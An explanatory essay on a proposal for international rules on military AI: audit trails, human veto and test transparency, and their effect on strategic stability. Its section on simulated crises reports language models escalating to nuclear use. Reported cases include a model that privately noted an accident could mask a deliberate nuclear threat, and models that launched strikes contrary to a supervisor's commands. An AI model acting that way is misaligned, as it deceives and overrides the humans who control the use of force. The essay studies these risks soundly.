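# Proposed international standards for audit trails, human veto authority and test transparency in military AI, and their effect on strategic stability

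## The proposal and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and strike them. Proposals for governing these uses range from bans to voluntary codes. Under one proposal, states would agree on three rules: military AI systems must keep auditable records, a person must be able to stop them, and states must disclose something about how they tested the systems.

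Vidhi Sharma and Sagar Vishnoi set out this proposal in 2026 in the Deccan Herald, an Indian daily newspaper. Sharma is head of responsible AI at Future Shift Labs, an AI policy think tank, and Vishnoi is its co-founder and director. They argue that India should press for binding norms or a treaty, and that it could mediate between technologically advanced militaries and developing countries that fear destabilisation. They want governments to present the rules as "a stabilising mechanism that reduces miscalculation and unintended escalation" and to stop describing regulation as a constraint on sovereignty.

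Sharma and Vishnoi wrote the article in response to the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, in which coordinated strikes reportedly hit more than a thousand sites. They write that tools such as Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, combined intelligence reports, satellite imagery and targeting data for the people planning the strikes. They worry more about the steady spread of AI into targeting, logistics and intelligence work than about fully autonomous weapons. When software cuts the time for a decision from days to hours or minutes, the officer who gives final approval may have very little left to decide.

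### The three measures

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of what a system received, produced and did, and of what people did with it. Its purpose is traceability, which means being able to trace an outcome to the data, software version and human decisions behind it. Sharma and Vishnoi also ask for "documented reasoning pathways", which are much harder to provide. A log can show that a model scored a building as a likely command post and that an officer approved the strike eleven seconds later, and still not show why the model gave the building that score.

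Human veto means a person's authority and practical ability to stop an action that a system proposes or has begun. An officer with the rank to cancel a strike but no time to look at the evidence lacks the practical ability, and so does not have a veto in this sense.

Test transparency means disclosing to other states or outside bodies how a system was tested and, at higher levels of transparency, the results. In their article, Sharma and Vishnoi mention only transparency measures "around testing and validation". They do not specify who would receive the information or how much of it would be shared.

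### Weapons that act and systems that advise

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator performing those steps. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the person who switched it on does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A decision-support system analyses data or recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, but leaves the decision to people.

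*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes examples of both that Israel has fielded. The air defence system Iron Dome identifies incoming missiles and mortar rounds, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, works out when it is safe to intercept them given the falling debris, and makes the final decision to engage. Gospel, a decision-support system that Israel used in its war with Hamas, combines data from many sources to suggest buildings and other structures as targets. Human analysts vet the suggestions, and more senior intelligence officers make the final choice.

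The division is, as Buchan says, "rather crude". People who work with a reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. If analysts approve nearly everything a system like Gospel suggests, the human decision is a formality and the machine has in effect picked the target. A proposal that covered only autonomous weapons would not address this problem or most of what Sharma and Vishnoi describe in Iran.

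Military writers classify the human role by its place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless a supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running. A weapon with a supervisor on the loop is still autonomous, since it selects and engages targets by itself. A veto also depends on how much the person knows and how long they have to think, which the labels don't cover.

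### Weapons reviews and the trouble with retraining

International humanitarian law limits how parties to a conflict may fight, and it applies to AI as to every other means of warfare. It prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective (distinction) and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage (proportionality). It also requires commanders to do everything feasible to minimise civilian harm (precautions). Humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI stresses.

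States are supposed to check new weapons against these and other rules before using them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This assessment is called a weapons review, and reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions on its use. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. A reviewer can approve it for use only under those conditions.

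More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol but review weapons as a matter of policy. India, which Sharma and Vishnoi hope will lead, has not joined either. Advisory software can also escape review. Buchan argues that Gospel needs a review because it feeds directly into targeting, which makes it a "means of warfare", but the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

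Updates and retraining make legal review harder because they can change a model's behaviour without altering anything visible, whereas a missile stays the same after its review. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, discuss such a case in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous weapon no longer recognise them as military objectives. Troops may need a software update within hours to fix this. Under US Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a system's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. That leaves open whether teaching the model to recognise tanks covered in tyres counts as such a modification. McKee and Colclough think the Army needs to draw that line more strictly, and they suggest letting legal advisers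 closer to the front carry out some reviews.

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Software that guards a state's own networks would need one if engineers modified it to pursue the enemy on the enemy's networks, but a drone would not need one just because it had become lighter. Sharma and Vishnoi go further and want scrutiny during training, deployment and updates, and again after strikes. Australia's official guide also extends reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life.

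The test of material change works well for changes an engineer can describe in advance, but badly for retraining. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that even small changes to a dataset can significantly shift a model's behaviour, often in ways that are hard to detect, and that proper testing can take longer than producing the next version. A military may therefore have to test a retrained model just to find out whether it needs a new review.

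Legal reviews also have a diplomatic use. Military AI has no international regime for verification (checking whether another party keeps an agreement), unlike nuclear and chemical weapons. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue that national reviews can partly fill this gap as a confidence-building measure, which is a step that helps rivals interpret each other's conduct more accurately, usually without strict verification. A state could explain at what points it reviews a system, and against which standards, without releasing any results.

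A weapons review is probably the closest existing practice to test transparency, but it assesses whether a force could use a weapon lawfully. A neighbouring state worried about an accidental attack will care more about what the weapon actually does, which testing establishes.

### Treaties, political commitments and technical standards

The word "rules" here can mean treaties, political commitments or technical standards. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a state that breaks it is legally responsible for the breach. A political commitment is a public promise without legal force. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States sponsored in 2023 and roughly 60 states have endorsed. A technical standard specifies details such as which events a log must contain or how to protect the log against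 later alteration. Engineers usually write standards through specialised bodies, and a standard binds nobody until a contract, a regulation or a treaty refers to it.

Sharma and Vishnoi want a treaty that includes technical standards, which is the most demanding combination. Such a treaty is not close to being agreed. The UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue for two more years, as the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

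Such a treaty would also add to existing law. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared seven sets of principles, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and NATO, with states' existing legal obligations. Liivoja concludes that traceability may not be strictly necessary for complying with any rule of international law, though it would help with compliance and with establishing accountability after a mishap. The ability to deactivate a misbehaving system also matches no specific rule, but it is indirectly linked to the requirement that forces cancel or suspend an attack once it turns out to be unlawful. They will struggle to do that with a system they cannot switch off.

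Liivoja warns treaty drafters against listing principles by name and leaving their definitions for later. Sharma and Vishnoi's proposal is open to the same criticism, because two governments could both agree to "human veto authority" while one meant an officer who studies each target and the other meant an emergency stop button.

### The argument in four premises

Sharma and Vishnoi write as advocates in a newspaper and do not set out their reasoning step by step. Two terms need fixing before anyone can test it. A miscalculation is a decision based on a false belief about what another state did, can do or intends. Unintended escalation is the growth of a conflict through accident, error or misreading when no leader chose that growth. Both can damage strategic stability, roughly the condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms. The argument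 then runs:

1. Military AI raises the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation.
2. Audit trails, human veto authority and test transparency lower that risk.
3. States can agree on these measures and can know well enough whether others comply.
4. The measures take from states no sovereignty worth keeping.

Therefore, states should adopt the measures.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. For example, AI might not raise the risk overall if better analysis corrects more false beliefs about an adversary than it creates. In that case, even if the measures worked as intended, they would address an added risk that does not exist.

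Even if the danger is real, the measures might do little to reduce it. If a state keeps perfect logs but classifies them, they help its own investigators without changing what its rival believes. Sharma and Vishnoi assert in their closing sentence that the measures would have a stabilising effect, but they never explain how. Most of their paper is about who is accountable for a strike that an algorithm helped to choose.

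The article itself gives evidence that states may be unable to agree on the proposed standards. It notes that the major military powers invest heavily in AI and resist binding constraints, and that no state wants to give up a relative advantage. It calls this tension structural. Compliance is a separate worry, because a government that signs in good faith cannot inspect another government's software.

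The premise about sovereignty is stronger than anything Sharma and Vishnoi wrote. They recommend a way of presenting regulation, and a rule can both stabilise relations between states and constrain those states, as arms control treaties generally do. The argument would work nearly as well with the weaker premise that whatever freedom states lose is worth less than the safety they gain. But that premise requires someone to weigh the two. The loss includes operational speed as well as legal independence, and Sharma and Vishnoi concede that militaries are preparing for conflicts "in which hesitation could be fatal".

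The measures could be worth having for legal accountability even if they did nothing for stability. With trustworthy records, investigators looking into a strike on a hospital could work out whether old data, a faulty update or a careless officer was to blame, and a court could act on their findings. This benefit doesn't depend on rivals feeling safer, so a state could adopt the measures alone, without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.

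## Strategic stability and how military AI might disturb it

The argument's first premise is that military AI makes miscalculation and unintended escalation more likely. Testing this premise requires knowing what keeps armed rivals from attacking each other. Cold War strategists worked out an answer for nuclear weapons, and most writing about military AI still relies on it.

### Stability and escalation

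*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides strategic stability into crisis stability, in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability, in which no state has an incentive to enlarge its nuclear force. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that some scholars use the term more broadly, to mean the absence of any military conflict between nuclear-armed states. The narrower meaning suits this argument better, because the broader one would also cover a war that both governments chose on accurate information rather than through miscalculation.

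*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites essays by Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter from the late 1950s. Schelling worried that two governments might go to war, although neither wanted to, because each feared the other was about to attack.

A simple calculation shows how fear of attack could lead a government to strike first. Suppose it loses nothing if peace holds, *a* if it strikes first, and *b* if its rival strikes first, where *b* is larger than *a*. If it believes its rival will attack with probability *p*, its expected loss is *p* × *b* if it waits and *a* if it strikes. Striking is therefore better when *p* exceeds *a*/*b*. When both sides have second-strike forces, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and hit back, striking first is nearly as ruinous as being struck first. If *a* is 95 and *b* is 100, a government would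 need to be more than 95% sure of an attack to gain by striking first. If a surprise attack could destroy most of the rival's missiles, *a* might drop to 40, and any suspicion above 40% would be enough. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of attack increases the other's.

AI could upset this balance by raising *p* (through a false alarm, for example), by lowering *a*/*b* (through better missile tracking), or by leaving leaders too little time to estimate *p* properly.

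Arms-race stability can fail even when crises do not escalate. According to SIPRI, Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that use AI. These missiles may make Pakistan feel safer, but India may then decide that it needs more interceptors.

Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when leaders choose a more violent course and understand what it means. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Soviet positions, as Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts. Had Kennedy agreed, the strikes would have been deliberate escalation.

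Inadvertent escalation, the subject of a 1991 book by the political scientist Barry Posen, occurs when leaders order an act but misjudge how the other side will see it. In May 2025 India fired conventionally armed cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The conflict did not go nuclear, but a Pakistani officer could have read the strike as an attempt to disable the nuclear arsenal.

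Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody ordered, as when a patrol drone's software misidentifies a fishing boat as an attacker and the drone sinks it. "Unintended escalation" covers both accidental and inadvertent escalation. Audit trails, human veto authority and test transparency can help only with unintended escalation, because a government that wants a larger war can escalate deliberately and still keep complete logs.

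### How AI could make a crisis worse

The most common worry is that leaders will have too little time to decide. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. That limit came mostly from the missile's speed and the short distance, and AI would add to the pressure less directly. Horowitz expects algorithms to speed up conventional war so much that leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or authorise commanders in advance to fire without asking. Both save time by removing a check. People in a hurry also tend to rely on intuition.

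False inputs are more dangerous when nobody has time to question them. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. That system did not use machine learning. Engineers would have to train one that did on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. An adversary could also feed it fabricated signals or corrupt its training data. An officer in Petrov's position who had watched the system perform well for years might not doubt a false warning.

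Two automated systems can also react to each other. Suppose one side's drone turns towards a ship. The ship's defensive software classes the turn as hostile and switches on its targeting radar. The drone's software treats the radar as preparation for an attack and fires. Each system has worked as its designers intended, and the exchange may happen too fast for a commander to intervene. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the term "flash wars" for conflicts that spread this fast.

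In an early test of how military AI might affect stability, the RAND Corporation ran a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*). The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, which suggests that commanders may loosen human control when the risk of escalation is high. A single wargame shows that this can happen but provides very little evidence of how often it would. Wong and colleagues recommended that militaries evaluate new systems, and new ways of operating them, for their potential to escalate a conflict.

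AI can also behave badly in conditions that nobody tested, and a serious crisis is almost by definition such a condition. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had language models play Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) take this as a sign that models sometimes reproduce the historical record when they should be reasoning about the current situation.

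AI could also disturb stability more slowly, by making states fear that their nuclear forces would not survive an attack. States hide missiles on mobile launchers and submarines so that no first strike can destroy them all. Drones and pattern-recognition software might find the launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might pick up the submarines. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) points out that if conventional missiles then became accurate enough to hit them, the owner would have a reason to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. This lowers *a*/*b* in the calculation above.

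Horowitz doubts the technology will work that well. A launcher can drive away before the missile arrives, and small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow a submarine for long. But governments act on what they believe rivals can do. SIPRI finds worries about such tracking in China and Russia. It also finds them in a 2024 Lawrence Livermore report, which argued for mobile American missiles because submarines might become easier to find.

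Finally, a state under attack may be unable to tell whether anyone ordered the attack. If an autonomous drone sinks a ship, the drone's owner may have ordered the strike, its software may have failed, or a third party may have hacked it. An accident can therefore look like aggression. A government that did order the attack can also blame the software, and a rival that knows this has less reason to believe an honest explanation of a later accident.

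### The case that AI makes crises safer

Most of these dangers depend on armed forces adopting AI carelessly. Horowitz questions whether they would do so with their most destructive weapons, because militaries want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control over escalation. In the United States, the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to using it in critical systems. Awareness of the risk could make governments more cautious.

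AI could even take pressure off leaders. Software that detects a missile launch sooner gives them more time to think. It also doesn't get tired or angry, as people do, and tired or angry people have often misread radar screens. Uncrewed bombers or submarines that stay out for months could make a small nuclear force harder to destroy, so its owner would have less reason to fire early. *Out of the Loop Again* describes a similar argument for automated retaliation, which is that a state certain of retaliating can wait. The model is a system like the Soviet "Dead Hand", which supposedly could pass on a launch order if an attack had cut off the leadership. The objection is that such a system might malfunction, and the mistake would be irreversible.

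Better analysis might also correct false beliefs about a rival. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical model that forecasts China's response to an American strike on a naval base: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A president would want such a forecast, but its precision could mislead, because no past war between nuclear powers can show whether the 10% should have been 1% or 40%.

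Horowitz thinks pessimists and optimists may each be right at different times. People tend to overrate a new technology at first, then distrust it even after it has improved, and only later judge its performance accurately. Automation bias does the most harm during the early overconfidence. Horowitz also concedes that the evidence to settle the dispute doesn't exist yet, because states have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear forces.

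### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first well-known set. In each run, copies of one language model played the leaders of eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored de-escalation at −2 points and nuclear use at 60. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

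All five models escalated early, even when the game began without a conflict, and none showed a significant fall in escalation by the end. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear use was much rarer than the later publicity might suggest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose it in the main runs. In the neutral scenario, it made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of those of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

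Those models are long obsolete, but tests of newer ones have not resolved the concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

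Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a tester who ran only games without deadlines would have thought it restrained. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference. The simulation also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the move. This happened at least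 once in 86% of games, and the opponent could not tell the accident from a decision. Claude wrote in a private note that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study relevant to the human veto, in which some of the 12 models launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands.

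Other experiments show how easily the advice changes. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. The research came from the think tank CSIS and from Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others.

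The models' answers also depended on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Differences between languages are harder to defend, yet *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

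This sensitivity can also be useful. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 words of instruction can remove a tendency to escalate, a careless or hawkish user could restore it just as easily.

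### What simulated play says about real governments

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study wargames, argue that a game between language models produces data only about language models. Human players draw on professional habits, institutional knowledge and a fear of consequences, while models draw on patterns in text. The published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie therefore find it unsurprising that models escalate.

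League and Dawson suspect that models escalate because of how the games are set up, including the objectives the models are given. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. When the models set their own aims, the crisis stayed short of war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was then told to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson don't claim to know the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and their models wrote out moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu. Even if they are right about objectives, that is not very reassuring, because a staff officer who asks a model for military options will nearly always give it an objective.

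*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The researchers had 107 experts play the game in 21 teams, then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate teams in the same game. The models matched the experts on about half of the 21 possible actions, but were more likely to escalate in the first of the two moves. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. Whether the simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the results, so these models were a poor guide to how different people would behave.

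Human players are not reliably peaceful either. The 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet, played by people, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models', and they note that experts can also disagree sharply. The experiments therefore cannot show that a government with AI advisers would be more dangerous than one without them, but they do show what kind of advice it might get and how much that advice can vary.

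### How strong the premise is

In nuclear command, the most popular version of the premise, in which a machine launches the missiles, is also the weakest. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of such a launch distracts from more realistic threats. States could still break their promises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet precedent and suggests that automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground, though it grants that AI might also decide more rationally than people. This fits Horowitz's main thesis that the more a state trusts its second-strike forces, the fewer risks it will take with AI. The premise is therefore more convincing for a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal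 and a nearby enemy than for the United States.

AI could more plausibly affect nuclear decisions indirectly, through warning systems, advice and fear of being tracked, and promises about the launch decision do not address these risks. It's much harder to say how far AI is driving the arms race, because the rivalries between nuclear powers would exist without it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and SIPRI estimates that China now has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

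The premise is probably strongest for conventional weapons. Autonomous weapons are already in service, and the promises about nuclear launch don't cover them. Two such systems could start a fight without either government deciding to. The fight might not stay conventional, because nuclear and conventional decisions are getting harder to keep apart, according to experts interviewed in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025). However, the experimental evidence is thin and comes largely from RAND's game.

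The reverse is true of decision support. There are plenty of measurements, and they show that language models can give escalatory advice and can change it when someone asks the same question again. But none of these experiments tested how officers respond to that advice. A commander who saw a model recommend a nuclear threat one day and negotiation the next might sensibly stop using it, while one who saw only the first answer and had ten minutes to decide might follow it.

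## Audit trails: what must be recorded and how the record can be trusted

Armed forces could learn how officers respond to a machine's advice by recording the advice and the response. At present outsiders mostly have to guess, as they have over an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. The strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026). Common Dreams reported that House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target and whether a human had checked. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation that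 attributed the strike to several causes, including overreliance on AI. Both accounts could be true, and a good log would show what the software displayed and what people did next.

Audit trails are easily confused with explanations, performance reports and after-action accounts. An explanation gives reasons for an output, for example that a model scored a building highly because of the antennas on its roof. A performance report gives averages, so it can show that a model recognised 94% of command posts in a test, but not whether it was right about a particular building. People write after-action accounts later, from interviews, memory and whatever records exist. These accounts can include conclusions that no log contains, such as who was negligent, but memories are unreliable. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's recordings contradicted the crew's accounts.

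The Minab inquiry is an after-action account. Investigators gave their findings to the US command for the Middle East in April. An official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An audit trail would have given investigators the steps in order from the start, though someone would still have had to interpret them.

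### What the log should contain

Sharma and Vishnoi don't list what a military log should record, but civilian engineering offers a starting point. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest recording inputs, outputs, confidence, the model's version, the data sources it used and any external actions it took. They also want synchronised clocks and a way to detect tampering. A military log would need more fields, above all the order that authorised force.

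| Field | What it holds | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor data, images and reports, with their dates, or a fingerprint of each | Whether the imagery was out of date |
| Version | The exact model and software in use | Whether a recent update changed the result |
| Settings | Score thresholds, permitted area, target types, time limits | Whether someone had lowered the score a building needed to count as a target |
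| Outputs | Recommendations, confidence scores and warnings | What the operator saw |
| Alternatives | Other targets or plans on the screen, including not attacking | Whether the display steered the operator towards one choice |
| Operator | Identity, each action and its time | Whether the operator opened the evidence, and for how long |
| Authority | The order to use force, who gave it and its limits | Who was responsible, and whether the attack stayed within the order |

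An audit log should include each warning the system gave and what the operator did about it. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A log that held only the recommendation and the approval would not show an investigator that the alerts existed.

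The log should also begin before a planner opens the target file, so that it includes earlier doubts about the target and decisions to revalidate it. A separate U.S. Senate letter cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the assessment of the Minab site as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating it as a target.

Storing a system's inputs is a practical difficulty. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, and generated plans that included attack routes and munitions. Copying all of those inputs into every log entry would be wasteful. The log could instead hold a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, which lets an investigator confirm that an image in the archive is the one the system used. But the fingerprint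 is useless once somebody deletes the image, so a standard also needs a rule on how long to keep the originals.

For an autonomous weapon, the operator's entries must show who switched it on, the target profile and limits they set, and any later chance for a supervisor to intervene. Confidence scores also need context, because a score of 0.9 that a building is a command post is informative only if about nine in ten buildings with that score are command posts.

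### When the system is a language model

Militaries use language models to summarise and combine intelligence, although, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting the Minab target. Language models are harder to log than an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a label and a score.

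A language model works from text that may contain the analyst's question, instructions the analyst never sees, the earlier conversation and documents found by a search tool. A change to any of these can change the answer. The log must therefore include the whole text in the order the model received it, along with every search or other tool call and its result. If a company hosts the model, the military also needs to know the exact version and have some assurance that the company will keep a copy after replacing it.

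The log has to include the model's answer, because re-running the model may not reproduce it. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs. Engineers can often prevent this in a laboratory by fixing the random seed and controlling the hardware and software, but a live service may not run under those conditions. Re-running the model can still help show whether the original answer was typical. If investigators ask the same question a hundred times and get the original recommendation only six times, they know that the officer acted on an unusual one.

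The officer may also have asked several times and passed on the answer that suited a plan, so the log should keep the discarded answers too.

The confidence field in an audit record is weak evidence when a language model fills it in. The words "high confidence" are more generated text, and reviewers should not treat them like a tested score. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer needs the same caution. It resembles the "documented reasoning pathways" that Sharma and Vishnoi want and is worth keeping, but it can omit whatever actually produced the answer.

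Finally, people copy generated text from one document to another. An analyst might paste a model's summary into a briefing, and a planner might then copy a sentence from the briefing into a target file. Unless the log records where that sentence came from, the officer who approves the strike may mistake the sentence for a human analyst's judgement.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A log is worth little if its owner can quietly edit it. Engineers guard against this with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also takes in the code of the entry before it:

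h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i, time i)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h(i)* is the code for entry *i*. Real hash functions are too complicated to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simplified one. Software turns the text of each record into a number, and *H* keeps the last three digits of 7 × the previous code + 3 × that number + the time in seconds. For the first entry, the previous code is 0.

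| Entry | Time | Record | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Model scores a building as a likely command post | 412 | 7×0 + 3×412 + 10 = 1,246 | 246 |
| 2 | 14 | Screen warns that the imagery is seven years old | 275 | 7×246 + 3×275 + 14 = 2,561 | 561 |
| 3 | 21 | Officer approves the target | 630 | 7×561 + 3×630 + 21 = 5,838 | 838 |
| 4 | 40 | Commander authorises the strike | 158 | 7×838 + 3×158 + 40 = 6,380 | 380 |

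The system then sends the last code, 380, to an outside body for safekeeping.

Suppose the strike turns out to have hit a school, and someone rewrites record 2 to say that the imagery was current. The new text has the number 290, so entry 2's code should now be 606 instead of the 561 in the log. The forger can replace 561 with 606, but then entry 3 fails, because its code depended on 561. Changing entry 3's code to 153 fixes it but breaks entry 4, whose code must then be changed to 585. The log is now consistent, and an auditor can detect the forgery only by comparing 585 with the original code, 380, held elsewhere.

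The deposit therefore matters as much as the chain. With only the last code, an auditor can tell that somebody changed the log but not which entry, whereas a deposit of all four codes would show that the change was in record 2. If a headquarters deposits a code once an hour, a forger has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries without leaving a trace.

The toy function has only 1,000 possible codes, so a forger could easily adjust the wording of the false record until the chain ended in 380 again. SHA-256, a widely used function, has about 10^77 possible codes, too many for this trial and error to work.

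### What a sealed record cannot prove

A matching code proves only that nobody altered the record after the deposit. The record could still have been false when the system wrote it, for example because a sensor reported the wrong position or an officer logged in with a colleague's card.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with their own instruments. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the checks under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired this year. The checks mainly confirmed that a neutron detector responded to a test source, and included little or no testing for software tampering. Proving such a device trustworthy remains an open problem in arms control, even though a neutron detector is far simpler than a targeting system.

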